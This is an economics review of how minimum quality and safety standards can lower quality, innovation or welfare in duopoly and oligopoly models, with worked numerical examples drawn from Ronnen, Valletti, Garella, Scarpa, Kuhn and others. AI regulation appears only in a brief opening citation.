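# When minimum standards backfire: economic models, evidence, and AI safety rules

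## What a minimum standard does and what counts as backfiring

A minimum standard, or floor, is a legal lower limit on the quality or safety of what a firm may sell. Governments set floors for cars, medicines, nurseries, banks and much else. Paolo Garella's *Are "innocuous" Minimum Quality Standards really innocuous?* (2004) presents a small model in which a floor affects firms even though every product already meets it. Two firms compete, and the better one can pay for research that makes quality cheaper to produce. If the law sets a floor exactly at the weaker firm's current quality, neither firm has to change anything, but the better firm spends less on research. The usual account, in which a floor removes the worst products and leaves the others as they were, does not include this effect.

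Without the floor, the weaker firm would respond to its rival's improvement by cutting its own quality, which is part of what makes the rival's research profitable. The floor prevents that cut and so makes the research less profitable. Garella offered the result as a counter-example, not a general truth, and left open whether the lost research was a loss to society. But it shows that a floor can affect firms that already meet it. In AI policy, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) also dispute the assumption that a floor affects only the firms beneath it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* argues that weak rules placed only on the firms that adapt a general-purpose model to particular uses can reduce safety.

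### Why governments set floors

The best-known argument for minimum standards starts from the problem that buyers cannot always judge quality before they buy. George Akerlof used the second-hand car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) to explain how bad products can drive out good ones. Hayne Leland argued in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) that this deterioration is general to markets where sellers know more than buyers, and asked whether a minimum standard could prevent it.

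Suppose the quality of the goods in a market runs evenly from 0 to 100. Each good is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer, so every sale would benefit both sides if buyers could see quality. Since they cannot, all goods sell at one price, equal to what the average good on offer is worth to a buyer. If every good is on offer, the average quality is 50 and the price is 75. Owners of goods better than 75 then withdraw, which lowers the average to 37.5 and the price to about 56. More owners withdraw, and the market unravels. A minimum standard of 40 prevents this. Goods between 40 and 100 average 70, so buyers pay 105, and even the owner of the best good is willing to sell.

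The floor also excludes goods below 40 that would have found willing buyers if everyone could see their quality. Leland therefore concluded that floors raise welfare in a number of cases but are not generally the best imaginable solution. He also expected a profession that writes its own standard to set it too high. According to the website Healthcare Economist, he thought certification, which tells buyers who is good without banning anybody, would probably do better than licensing. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that "lemons" markets are a general phenomenon but found that Leland's case for licensing depends on how suppliers' opportunity costs (what they give up by serving this market) change. He concluded that when those costs decrease, quality is not generally too low and licensing is not always desirable.

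Chambers and Weiss (1990), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Asymmetric Information*, raised a harder objection. They looked for the best possible policy in a market for oranges where no buyer, court or official can verify quality at the time of sale. If better oranges cost more to grow, high-quality growers can prove their quality only by selling so little that low-quality growers would not find it worthwhile to imitate them. Under the best policy, the lowest-quality growers therefore sell the most, so it never includes a minimum standard, which would exclude them. Chambers and Weiss did not deny Leland's claim that a minimum standard can improve on an unregulated market. They also assumed that officials cannot verify quality, which any legal standard requires, so their result applies less strongly where an official can test a brake or count the staff in a nursery.

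Harm to third parties can justify a minimum standard even when buyers are fully informed. Ecchia and Lambertini (2001), in *Endogenous Timing and Quality Standards in a Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, list such harms, which economists call externalities, alongside paternalism as the grounds on which governments judge that firms offer too little quality. A car with bad brakes may kill a pedestrian who had no part in the sale. Buyer and seller can both know exactly what they are trading and still settle on too little safety, because neither bears the harm to the pedestrian. A minimum standard may reduce this problem, but better labelling does not.

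### Weak floors, binding floors and best replies

The *unregulated level* is the quality or safety that a firm would choose without a rule. A *weak floor* is at or below every firm's unregulated level, and a *binding floor* is above at least one firm's. When two firms would choose different qualities, a floor between them binds only the lower-quality firm. The floor's effect on the higher-quality firm depends on that firm's *best reply*, the quality that earns it the most given its rival's quality. Qualities are *strategic substitutes* if a firm's best reply to a rival's higher quality is to lower its own, and *strategic complements* if its best reply is to raise it.

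Garella (2003), in *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards*, has a model that yields a tidy example of substitutes. Buyers there care about quality and also have a favourite brand, and firm B pays more than firm A for any given quality. With convenient values for the strength of brand attachment (1/3) and for B's cost disadvantage (4/3), the best replies become

A = (1 − B)/2 and B = (1 − A)/3,

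where the letters stand for the two firms' qualities. Only one pair satisfies both equations: A = 0.40 and B = 0.20. Now impose a floor of 0.30. B has to move up to 0.30, and A answers with (1 − 0.30)/2 = 0.35. The leader drops because extra quality earns more for a firm with more customers and a fatter margin, and B's improvement has taken some of both.

To illustrate complements, we can give A a different invented rule, A = 0.30 + B/2. A again chooses 0.40 when B is at 0.20, but when the floor pushes B to 0.30, A rises to 0.45. This kind of response appears in models where products differ only in quality and the better firm has reason to keep its distance from a rival that is catching up. The same floor, applied at the same starting point, can therefore raise or lower the quality of the best product, and the wording of the standard doesn't show which will happen.

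### Lower quality, less innovation, lower welfare

A rule *backfires* if it leaves the regulated attribute lower than it would be with no rule. With more than one firm, whether a rule has backfired can depend on whether one looks at the worst product, the best one or the average. In the example with substitutes, the floor of 0.30 raises the worst product from 0.20 to 0.30, lowers the best from 0.40 to 0.35, and raises average quality, weighted by sales, from 0.320 to 0.326. A lower floor of 0.22 reduces the best product to 0.39 and the average to 0.319. These changes are tiny, but Garella also concludes that the average may rise or fall. The worst product is probably the one that matters for a drug that poisons people, while the best is perhaps the one that matters for a technology that everyone eventually copies.

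A minimum standard can also reduce innovation, which is harder to see. Suppose that, in the same two-firm market, A can pay for research that cuts its cost of quality by a sixth. With no floor, the equations from Garella's 2004 paper show A's quality rising to 0.57, B's falling to 0.14, and A's profit before paying for the research rising from 0.160 to 0.204. With a floor at 0.20, B's current quality, A's quality rises only to 0.53 and its profit only to 0.178. The research is therefore worth 0.044 to A without the floor and 0.018 with it, so a project that costs 0.03 goes ahead only if there is no floor. An official who compared the market before and after the rule would find qualities of 0.40 and 0.20 both times and would call the rule harmless, missing the better product that A would have made without it.

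*Welfare* is consumer surplus (the most buyers would pay, minus what they do pay) plus firms' profits. Harm to third parties counts only where a model includes it. A floor can raise quality and still lower welfare. Suppose a basic heater costs 8 to make and is worth 12 to a buyer, while a better one costs 12 and is worth 14. If sellers charge what the heaters cost to make, the buyer chooses the basic one and gains 4. A floor that bans the basic heater leaves the buyer with the better one and a gain of only 2. But if fumes from the basic heater do 3 worth of damage to the neighbours, and the model counts that damage, the unregulated sale is worth only 1 to society. The regulated sale is still worth 2, so the floor raises welfare. Much of the disagreement about particular floors is about whether a problem like the fumes exists and how large it is.

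Where buyers can judge quality and no third party suffers, economists have had little patience with floors. Chambers and Weiss report a result of Nancy Bockstael's that a floor then leaves producers and consumers both worse off, since all it does is remove options. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, agreed about informed buyers and then worked out what changes when buyers learn quality only after the purchase and go by the seller's record. A firm with a good name could always sell one batch of rubbish at the high price and vanish. Good products must therefore carry a premium that makes it more profitable to keep the good name, and in equilibrium the price of quality q is

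p(q) = c(q) + r[c(q) − c(q₀)].

Here c(q) is the cost of making quality q, q₀ is the legal minimum, and r is the interest rate over the time buyers take to notice a cut in quality. If a good product costs 30 to make, the worst legal one costs 10, and r is 0.1, the good one sells for 32. Raising the minimum so that the worst legal product costs 20 to make lowers the price of the good one to 31, because sellers now save less by cheating. Buyers who want good products gain, some people who had stayed out of the market return, and buyers who wanted the cheap product can no longer get it. At the minimum that maximises welfare in Shapiro's model, some buyers would prefer a lower minimum and others a higher one.

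In the two-firm example, too, the minimum standard raises average quality but lowers welfare. Under the floor of 0.30, buyers as a group gain about 0.022, mostly because the two products become more alike and A's price falls, but the firms lose about 0.027. In other models, some of these effects have the opposite sign. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards Under Cournot Competition*, traces one reversal to whether firms compete over quantity or over price.

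A low minimum standard can also help even if every firm would meet it anyway. Garella and Petrakis (2004), in *Minimum Quality Standards and consumers' information*, consider buyers who are unsure of a product's quality. The standard rules out the worst quality they might fear, which raises the quality they expect and so raises a firm's return on investing in quality.

### How a floor can do harm

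Five routes account for most of the cases in the literature.

- A competitor lowers its own quality in reply to the improvement that the floor has forced on its rival, as A does above.
- A firm that cannot meet the floor at a profit leaves the market, and the firms that remain face less competition. Ecchia and Lambertini associate this danger with quality that comes from a fixed outlay such as research; in their own model quality raises the cost of each unit instead, and no firm exits.
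- Firms comply with what the rule measures and save on what it does not, so that an employer obliged to hire more staff may hire less experienced ones.
- The leading firm does less research, because the floor keeps weaker rivals from falling behind.
- Where several firms contribute to one product, one of them spends less on safety because the law obliges another to make up the difference.

Research on car safety adds an argument about how users, rather than competitors, respond to a rule. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers take more risks once regulation has made a crash less harmful to them, and concluded that extra deaths outside the car cancelled the lives saved inside it. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed that conclusion. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety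 regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering gains were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or none. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* reports that most tests have found some offsetting, though using aggregate data that cannot track individual drivers. Even a complete offset would leave the car itself as safe as the rule had made it, so the policy would fail but would not backfire in the sense defined above.

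## Two competing firms and a quality floor

Garella's example, in which a floor makes the best product worse, works only if buyers have favourite brands. Most economists who study minimum standards start from a simpler market, where products differ only in quality and everybody would choose the better one if the two cost the same. In that market, a moderate floor that leaves both firms in business raises the quality of both products. The floor can still lower welfare, depending mostly on how hard the firms compete after choosing their quality levels.

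### The model

Buyers differ in their taste for quality, θ, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A buyer who pays price p for a product of quality s gains θs − p. Each buyer buys at most one unit, and buys nothing if both products are too expensive for them.

Two firms each choose a quality. Developing a product of quality s has a one-time cost of s²/2, however many units the firm sells. Making the units costs nothing. Once both qualities are public, the firms compete by choosing either prices or quantities.

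Let H be the higher quality and L the lower. Buyers with the strongest taste for quality, θ, buy the H product, those in the middle buy the L product, and the rest buy nothing. A buyer indifferent between the two products has a θ equal to the price difference divided by H − L. A buyer indifferent between the L product and buying nothing has a θ equal to that product's price divided by L.

If the firms set prices, and each sets the one that earns it the most given its rival's, they end up with these revenues:

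- high-quality firm: 4H²(H − L)/(4H − L)²
- low-quality firm: HL(H − L)/(4H − L)²

Both firms' revenues contain the factor H − L. If the two products were identical, revenue would be zero, because the firms would undercut each other until the price reached zero. They therefore have a strong reason to keep their products different.

If the firms set quantities instead, the revenues are:

- high-quality firm: H(2H − L)²/(4H − L)²
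- low-quality firm: H²L/(4H − L)²

The profit formulas no longer contain the factor H − L. Two firms selling identical products of quality s would still earn s/9 each, so they have much less reason to avoid similar qualities.

Now go back a step, to the choice of quality. A firm keeps improving its product until a little more quality would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. With a cost of s²/2, the extra cost at quality s is simply s. Under price competition this gives two conditions, one for each firm:

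4H(4H² − 3HL + 2L²)/(4H − L)³ = H

H²(4H − 7L)/(4H − L)³ = L

Under quantity competition the conditions are:

(16H³ − 12H²L + 4HL² − L³)/(4H − L)³ = H

H²(4H + L)/(4H − L)³ = L

Firms competing on price settle on qualities of 0.2533 and 0.0482, and firms competing on quantity settle on 0.2519 and 0.0902. *Minimum Quality Standard Under Cournot Competition and Pollution* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2011) reports the same qualities for quantity competition. The better product has almost the same quality in both markets, but the worse one has about a fifth of the better one's quality under price competition and more than a third under quantity competition.

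### One floor in each market

Suppose the law sets a quality floor of 0.06 under price competition and 0.10 under quantity competition. Each floor binds only the low-quality firm, which raises its quality just to the floor. The high-quality firm already complies but raises its quality too. Surplus, profits and welfare below are in thousandths, and small differences in the totals are due to rounding.

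| | Prices, no floor | Prices, floor 0.06 | Quantities, no floor | Quantities, floor 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | 0.2533 | 0.2552 | 0.2519 | 0.2524 |
| Worse product | 0.0482 | 0.0600 | 0.0902 | 0.1000 |
| Share of people buying the better product | 52.5% | 53.1% | 45.1% | 44.5% |
| Share buying the worse product | 26.2% | 26.6% | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Consumer surplus | 43.22 | 46.60 | 40.17 | 41.19 |
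| High-quality firm's profit | 24.44 | 22.52 | 19.47 | 18.14 |
| Low-quality firm's profit | 1.53 | 1.44 | 2.73 | 2.70 |
| Welfare | 69.18 | 70.56 | 62.38 | 62.02 |

The high-quality firm's response does not depend on these particular numbers. For a small increase in L, the revenue it would get from a further improvement rises at a rate of 8HL(5H + L)/(4H − L)⁴ under price competition and 8HL(H − L)/(4H − L)⁴ under quantity competition. Both rates are positive whenever H is above L, so the firm gains more from improving when its rival improves, and qualities are strategic complements for it. Starting from the unregulated level, the high-quality firm adds only about 0.14 of whatever the floor adds to its rival's quality under price competition, and about 0.04 under quantity competition, so the gap between them still narrows.

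### Why buyers gain more than firms lose under price competition

Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) analyzes the case where firms compete on price. In the model, firms that would have met the standard anyway raise their quality to escape the tougher price competition, but they only partly succeed because the standard narrows the range in which products can differ. Quality-adjusted prices fall. Compared with the unregulated market, every consumer is better off, more people buy, and all buyers choose higher quality. Ronnen concluded that an appropriately chosen standard raises welfare even if no third party benefits from the better products.

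The worked example matches his conclusions on each point. The price of the better product falls from 0.108 to 0.104 even though the product has improved. The worse product's price rises from 0.010 to 0.012, but by less than its quality does. The share of people who buy something rises from 78.7% to 79.7%.

A price cut doesn't by itself change total welfare, because customers gain what the firm loses. Welfare here is the value of the products to the people who buy them, minus the cost of developing them. The floor of 0.06 raises that value by 2.5 thousandths and the development cost by 1.1 thousandths, so welfare rises. Without the floor, the low-quality firm keeps its quality very low to avoid a price war, which leaves many improvements that could be made at low cost.

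Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, attributes to Ronnen the further claim that the low-quality firm's profit rises because the rule commits it to a quality that buyers then pay for. The claim has a real basis, since under price competition the low-quality firm earns more when its rival raises its quality further. The low-quality firm can't bring this about on its own, because both firms choose quality at the same time and a promise to improve would not be credible, whereas a legal requirement is.

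In the worked example, however, the floor lowers the low-quality firm's profit from 1.53 to 1.44. Ronnen's claim that the firm gains holds, but only for floors up to about 0.0485, less than 1% above the quality the firm would have chosen anyway. Within that range it gains at most roughly a thousandth of 1% of its profit, so with these costs a low-quality firm would have no practical reason to lobby for a floor.

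Ronnen's conclusion also depends on the floor being "appropriately chosen". Welfare keeps rising as the floor goes up, reaching about 74 thousandths at 0.095. At about 0.096, the low-quality firm can no longer cover its development cost and leaves. With no rival to stay ahead of, the remaining firm chooses a quality of 0.25 and sells to half of the buyers. Welfare drops to 62.5 thousandths, below the unregulated 69.2. The best product on sale is also slightly worse than it was with no rule (0.25 against 0.2533), although the average product is much better because the low-quality one is gone. A regulator who raised the floor step by step would see welfare improve steadily until the market became a monopoly.

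### Why firms lose more than buyers gain under quantity competition

Valletti kept the fixed development costs but had firms compete on quantities instead of prices in the second stage, and found that a mildly restrictive standard "unambiguously reduces total welfare". Napel and Oldehaver (2009), in *A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, prove this for the quadratic cost used here. Every increase in the floor lowers both firms' profits and raises consumer surplus, but the combined loss of profit is always larger than the gain to consumers. This holds for every binding floor that lets both firms survive, up to about 0.187 in the table's units.

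When firms compete on quantity, a floor raises qualities just as it does in Ronnen's market, but a floor of 0.10 adds 1.0 thousandth to development costs and only 0.7 thousandths to the value of the products to their buyers. One reason is that the two products were closer in quality before the floor than in Ronnen's market, so improving the worse one brings less benefit. The other is that some buyers change what they buy. The worse product becomes a closer substitute for the better one, and some people switch to it, which reduces the better product's share from 45.1% to 44.5%. The worse product's ratio of price to quality also rises slightly, from 0.275 to 0.277, so a few of the buyers with the weakest taste for quality stop buying either product.

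Under quantity competition, even a very mild floor does not help the low-quality firm. Its rival responds by improving quality, which lowers the low-quality firm's profit instead of raising it as under price competition.

An official may find it hard to tell whether a real market fits the quantity case or the price case. Napel and Oldehaver suggest reading the quantity case as a market where firms commit to capacity and then let prices adjust, as airlines do with seats on a route or farmers do with a season's planting. Firms that can quickly serve any customer attracted by a lower price are closer to the price case. Many industries lie somewhere in between, and the models with fixed costs give no reason to expect a standard's effect to have the same sign in all of them.

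### Quality that makes each unit dearer

In some industries, higher quality raises the cost of every unit rather than the development budget, as when better bread needs better flour in every loaf. *Duopoly and quality standards* (Crampes and Hollander, 1995) models price competition in such a market, assuming that everybody buys one of the two products. Ronnen's result that all consumers gain does not always hold here. As *Minimum Quality Standards and Collusion* (Ecchia and Lambertini, 1995) describes it, everybody gains only if the standard brings the two products close enough together in quality, and otherwise only buyers of the worse product do. If the high-quality firm responds by raising its own quality a lot, it restores much of the gap, and its customers pay more for quality they did not particularly want.

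Ecchia and Lambertini write that a quality floor always raises total welfare in Crampes and Hollander's model, but Napel and Oldehaver write that it can lower welfare. This happens when the high-quality firm's unit costs don't rise steeply enough with quality to keep the firm from widening the quality gap.

Ecchia and Lambertini solved an example in full, with a unit cost equal to the square of quality. When tastes run from 4 to 5 and there is no rule, the firms choose qualities of 2.625 and 1.875, split the market evenly and earn 0.1875 each. The floor that maximises welfare is 2.20, and it raises welfare from 5.016 to 5.039. The high-quality firm raises its quality to 2.73, an increase a third the size of its rival's. The low-quality firm now serves 64% of the market and its profit rises 18% to 0.222, while the high-quality firm's profit falls to 0.067. Because the low-quality firm gains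 so much, Ronnen's claim about that firm holds much more strongly when quality raises unit costs than in his own setting.

Ecchia and Lambertini add that buyers of the better product lose from a quality floor if tastes for quality are strong enough. When tastes range from 4 to 5, though, these buyers' combined surplus falls only because there are fewer of them. Each individual buyer is slightly better off with the floor than without it.

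Napel and Oldehaver repeated Valletti's analysis of quantity competition with unit costs that rise with quality, and found that a quality floor still lowers total welfare in every case. The low-quality firm can now gain from a very mild floor, and consumers as a group gain from a mild one but lose from a stricter one.

### Markets that the cheaper firm leads

In the standard model the high-quality firm always earns more. That fits some markets badly, because makers of luxury cars and organic food usually have small market shares and sometimes small profits. Kuhn (2000), in *Low Quality Leadership in Vertically Differentiated Duopoly*, explains such markets by adding a baseline benefit that every buyer gets whatever the product's quality, such as a car's ability to get its owner to work. The larger this benefit is compared with what people will pay for quality, the more they care about price.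 Kuhn also assumes that better products cost more per unit to make, that the firms compete on price, and that quality can vary only within a fixed range.

The low-quality firm then earns the higher profit whenever the strongest taste for quality in the market is below

c + u/√(HL),

where c is the cost of a unit of quality and u is the baseline benefit. To see what a floor does in such a market, take qualities that can run from 1 to 3, c = 1, u = 0.9, and tastes from 0 to 1.3. The firms go to the two ends of the range. The low-quality firm sells to 44% of people and earns 0.168. The high-quality firm sells to 19% and earns 0.093.

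A quality floor of 1.1 leaves the better product's quality at 3 and raises the price of the worse product from 1.38 to 1.47. Both firms' profits fall, to 0.152 and 0.090. The share of people who buy anything falls from 63% to 60%. Consumer surplus falls from 0.304 to 0.303, and welfare from 0.565 to 0.545.

Kuhn shows that a quality floor always lowers welfare in a market where the low-quality firm earns more, even though the firms compete on price as in Ronnen's model. Consumer surplus falls when people care little about quality and can rise when they care somewhat more. Before the floor, the low-quality firm was already selling the most basic product that still works, which is what its customers wanted, so it had not neglected any worthwhile improvement. Neither firm's quality falls, and the high-quality firm either stays at the top of the range or moves up.

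The later version of this work is Kuhn's *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (2007). According to Napel and Oldehaver's summary, it shows that Ronnen's result, that a floor raises surplus under price competition, holds only if the baseline benefit is small relative to the benefit that depends on quality. Kuhn warns against reading his result as a case against regulation, since his measure of welfare leaves out harm to third parties and buyers who cannot judge quality.

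### Adding harm to third parties

Lambertini and Tampieri add such a harm, pollution from production, to Valletti's market. The damage is b times the square of the total number of units sold. With b = 0.1, the best floor is 0.0992. It raises the better product's quality from 0.2519 to 0.2523 and cuts total sales from 72.5% to 72.3% of people. Profits and consumer surplus together fall by about 0.33 thousandths, but the damage falls by 0.39 thousandths, so welfare rises from 9.75 to 9.81 thousandths. A binding floor can therefore raise welfare even under quantity competition.

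The gain from the floor is small. Damage in this model depends on how many units people buy, not on their quality, so the floor helps by putting a few people off buying. A tax on sales would do this more directly. The floor also helps only if the damage is very large. At the unregulated qualities, Lambertini and Tampieri's condition requires b to exceed about 0.087, and at that value pollution already wipes out nearly three quarters of the surplus that the market creates.

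Safety is a different case because a safer product does less harm per unit. Ronnen notes that, under price competition, his results favour minimum standards even more if the use of high-quality products benefits others, as it does with safety products. The same reasoning can reverse Valletti's conclusion at a lower threshold than pollution needs. Suppose each unit of quality bought is worth a fixed amount e to bystanders. In the table's quantity market, the floor of 0.10 raises the total quality bought from 0.1384 to 0.1401, which makes up for the lost 0.35 thousandths of welfare if e is at least about 0.21. The average person in this market values a unit of quality at 0.5, so the floor raises welfare if bystanders get a bit over two fifths of what that person would get from the same improvement. That is plausible for a car's brakes but not for the softness of its seats.

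### Firms that meet again and again

So far the firms have competed only once. Firms that compete every season may agree to keep prices high or output low, but the agreement lasts only if each firm prefers its share of future profits to a one-time gain from cheating. Economists measure how hard collusion is to sustain with the *critical discount factor*, the smallest weight that firms must put on next season's profit, relative to this season's, for collusion to hold. If it is 0.8, firms must value a pound of next season's profit at 80 pence or more today. A floor changes what firms earn from colluding, cheating and competing, so it can make collusion easier or harder.

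Napel and Oldehaver worked this out for Valletti's market. Firms fix their qualities once and set quantities every season. If they collude, and one can pay the other, they sell only the better product. The low-quality firm produces nothing, keeps its product ready as a threat, and receives a payment from its rival. Cheating, for the high-quality firm, means keeping the money. The critical discount factor is

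(12H − 3L)/(16H − 6L),

which is 0.789 without a floor and 0.794 with a floor of 0.10. It rises mainly because the low-quality firm must now maintain a better product that it doesn't sell, so there is less profit to share.

Firms that give next season a weight of 0.79 collude when there is no floor, and welfare is 58.7 thousandths a season. The floor of 0.10 ends the collusion and raises welfare to 62.0 (last column of the table). Valletti's loss remains, since competition without a floor would give 62.4, but these firms would not compete without one. Napel and Oldehaver find that some floor raises welfare by ending collusion if the weight is between 0.789 and 0.825. Below that range, firms would not collude anyway, so a floor only lowers welfare. Above it, a floor strict enough to stop collusion either lowers welfare more than the collusion does or drives the low-quality firm out.

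In this example, the only product on sale while the firms collude has a quality of 0.252. Once the floor ends the collusion, a second product with a quality of 0.10 goes on sale, and the average quality of what people buy falls to 0.194. Looking only at average quality would make the rule seem harmful, even though the better product improves slightly and almost 50% more people buy something, including many who had been priced out.

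When firms compete on price, whether a quality floor makes collusion easier or harder depends on how quality affects costs. According to Ecchia and Lambertini, Häckner showed in 1994 that firms can sustain price collusion more easily when their products are more alike. Napel and Oldehaver trace this to his assumption that quality affects only fixed costs. The high-quality firm profits from competition when its rival's quality is much lower, so it gains little from colluding. A floor reduces that advantage, which in Häckner's setting makes the firm more willing to collude. Ecchia and Lambertini find that when quality raises unit costs, a floor instead makes collusion harder, provided buyers' taste for quality is strong enough. The effect on collusion could therefore undo part of Ronnen's gain in some price-setting industries and add to it in others.

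Napel and Oldehaver argue that regulators considering a floor for another reason, such as safety, should also weigh its effect on collusion. They do not recommend floors as a way to fight cartels, because heavier fines and leniency for whistle-blowers would probably do that with less distortion.

### Only welfare can fall

Ronnen's followers and Valletti's disagree about how a quality floor affects welfare, but they agree that it improves both products in either version of the basic model. The floor in Valletti's model lowers welfare but does not backfire, so his result is not evidence that floors make products worse or less safe.

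A floor can lower the quality of the best product while both firms stay in the market only if the high-quality firm has a reason to lower its quality when its rival improves. The basic model gives it no such reason when the floor is moderate, but brand loyalty does in Garella's model. Farzin and Akao (2013), in *Environmental quality in a differentiated duopoly facing a minimum quality standard*, find that a floor's effects are ambiguous in general and depend on how closely the products substitute for each other, the firms' costs of quality and their market shares. The high-quality firm may also lower its quality if there is a third firm, or if firms do research before choosing quality.

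## Floors that hold back the best firm

How much a floor lowers the quality of the best product depends on why the best firm responds to it. In a model with a third firm, the best product loses 0.1% of its quality. With brand loyalty, it can lose more than a third. Where a floor discourages research, the best product can end up about 40% worse than it would be without one.

### A third firm

Scarpa (1998), in *Minimum Quality Standards with More Than Two Firms*, added a third firm to the market where firms compete on price. Pezzino presents Scarpa's results alongside new ones for quantity competition. Without a rule, the three firms choose qualities of 0.2527, 0.0497 and 0.0095, in the units of the previous section. Suppose the law sets a floor of 0.0145, about 50% above the lowest of these.

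The middle firm then has a closer rival below it. Improving its product moves it away from that rival, but also moves it closer to the best firm and raises its development costs. On balance, it raises its quality to 0.0510. The best firm cuts its quality to 0.2524.

The best firm lowers its quality because the firms' prices depend on one another. When it improves its product, the gap between it and the middle firm widens, and the middle firm can charge a little more. This lets the best firm raise its own price further. When a floor improves the cheapest product, the middle firm can't raise its price as much, so the best firm earns less from improving. The middle firm also raises its quality, which gives the best firm a reason to improve and keep its distance, but Scarpa found that the lower earnings from improving have the larger effect.

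The average quality of what people buy falls as well, from 0.1614 to 0.1609. Pezzino calls this a "very serious" perverse effect and gives fire alarms as an example of where it would matter. The effect is less alarming than that, because the best product loses only about 0.1% of its quality and the other two improve. The average falls because more people buy cheap products. The share of people who buy anything rises from 90.8% to 91.6%, while the best firm's share of sales slips from 57.5% to 56.9%. If the firms' shares of sales had stayed the same, average quality would have risen to 0.1623. If the products were fire alarms, more homes would have one, and the total quality bought would be about half a percent higher.

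Pezzino found that under quantity competition, the best firm raises its quality and the middle firm lowers its own. Rivalry is milder in this case, so the middle firm doesn't find it worthwhile to pay for a wider quality gap over the worst product. The table shows the effects of a very mild floor per unit of quality it adds to the worst product.

| | Price competition (Scarpa) | Quantity competition (Pezzino) |
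|---|---|---|
| Best product's quality | −0.061 | +0.012 |
| Middle product's quality | +0.226 | −0.010 |
| Average quality bought | −0.124 | +0.153 |
| Consumer surplus | +0.141 | +0.048 |
| Combined profits | −0.149 | −0.076 |
| Welfare | −0.007 | −0.028 |

The floor lowers average quality only under price competition, but it reduces welfare more under quantity competition. The middle firm's cut under quantity competition is tiny, and it disappears if the floor is much stricter.

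A floor's effect on national welfare depends on whose profits the government counts. Pezzino finds that a floor raises national welfare under both kinds of competition if the best firm is foreign and the government ignores its profits. The loss remains when the only foreign firm makes the worst product. A government whose country lacks the best firm therefore has a reason to support a floor that it would reject if that firm were domestic.

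### Brand loyalty

In Garella's 2003 model of brand loyalty, everybody buys one of the two products, and the better firm's best choice of quality is always two thirds of its market share. A floor takes customers from the better firm, so that firm invests less.

The effect was small in this report's opening example, where the best product's quality fell from 0.40 to 0.35. It is much larger when brand loyalty is weaker, because customers switch more readily. In a case Garella studies, brand loyalty has a strength of 1/4 and the weaker firm pays twice as much as the leader for the same quality. Without a rule, the leader chooses a quality of 0.556 and has 83% of the market, while the weaker firm chooses 0.056.

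Suppose the floor is halfway between them, at 0.306. The leader's share drops to 53% and its quality to 0.356. The average quality of what people buy falls from 0.472 to 0.332. The firms' combined profit falls from 0.204 to 0.095, although the weaker firm gains slightly. Buyers as a group also lose a little, because the leader's price drops by 0.15 but its quality drops by 0.20. Unlike Scarpa's, this is a clear case of backfiring, because the best quality and the average quality both fall sharply. Besides the weaker firm, only the people who already bought its product and some of those who switch to it gain.

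A stricter floor would not bring average quality back to 0.472 while both firms remain in the market. Once the floor passes 1/3, both firms sell exactly the minimum, and at about 0.354 the weaker firm can no longer cover its costs and leaves.

The result depends on buyers knowing the quality of what they buy. Garella also considers two firms with equal costs and buyers who are unsure of both products. Each buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be as good as its maker intended, a third better, or harmful, so on average buyers value it at a third of its true quality. A floor that rules out harmful products raises this to seven ninths. Improvements then win more customers, and under the same formulas each firm raises its quality from 0.11 to 0.26. Neither firm was selling a harmful product, so the floor changed only buyers' beliefs. Garella warns that other beliefs can give the opposite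 result.

If buyers doubt only one firm, perhaps because it is new to the market, the same kind of reassurance makes the established leader cut its quality, since its rival now looks better. *Minimum quality standards in a horizontally differentiated market* (Maxwell 2000) is more favourable to floors. It covers products that firms can make greener only by making them worse in some other way. For these products, environmental labels may not start the hoped-for competition over quality, but adding a well-chosen floor may benefit every consumer.

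### Research under a floor that binds nobody

Garella's 2004 note concerns how much the leader spends on research, and the details show how low a floor can be and still do harm. Brand loyalty in this example is 1/3, and quality costs the weaker firm, B, twice what it costs the leader, A, at the start. Let g be A's cost of quality, which starts at 1 and falls with research. The best replies are

A = (1 − B)/(3g − 1) and B = (1 − A)/5.

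With g = 1, A chooses 0.444 and B chooses 0.111. A's profit, before it pays for any research, is

(1 + A − B)²/6 − gA²/2,

which comes to 0.198.

Suppose A can choose among three research programmes. The first cuts g by 10% and costs 0.010, the second cuts it by 20% and costs 0.030, and the third cuts it by 30% and costs 0.080.

Under the 30% programme with no floor, g = 0.7 and A's reply becomes (1 − B)/1.1. Solving the two equations gives A = 0.889 and B = 0.022. The weaker firm has nearly abandoned quality because it has lost most of its customers. A's profit rises by 0.107 to 0.304, so the programme leaves a net gain of 0.027.

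Suppose there is a floor of 0.111, equal to B's quality before the research. B can no longer lower its quality, so A chooses (1 − 0.111)/1.1 = 0.808. A's profit rises by only 0.054, less than the programme's cost of 0.080. The same steps give the following net gains for the other programmes and for a floor of 0.05.

| Cut in A's cost of quality | No floor | Floor of 0.05 | Floor of 0.111 |
|---|---|---|---|
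| 10% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 20% | 0.021 | 0.021 | −0.002 |
| 30% | 0.027 | 0.010 | −0.026 |

Without a floor, A picks the 30% programme and its product reaches a quality of 0.889. With a floor of 0.111, A picks the 10% programme and reaches 0.523. Even a floor of 0.05, less than half the quality of the worst product on sale, leads A to pick the 20% programme instead of the 30% one and reach 0.667. The more ambitious the research, the further B would retreat, so a very low floor discourages only the biggest projects.

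The lost research greatly reduces welfare in this example. With the 0.111 floor, welfare is 0.17 lower than with no floor, and buyers lose more than 0.17. The weaker firm earns 0.045 instead of 0.002, so it has good reason to support a rule that seems to require nothing of it. The outcome depends on the cost of research. If the 30% programme cost 0.030 instead of 0.080, A would choose it with or without either floor.

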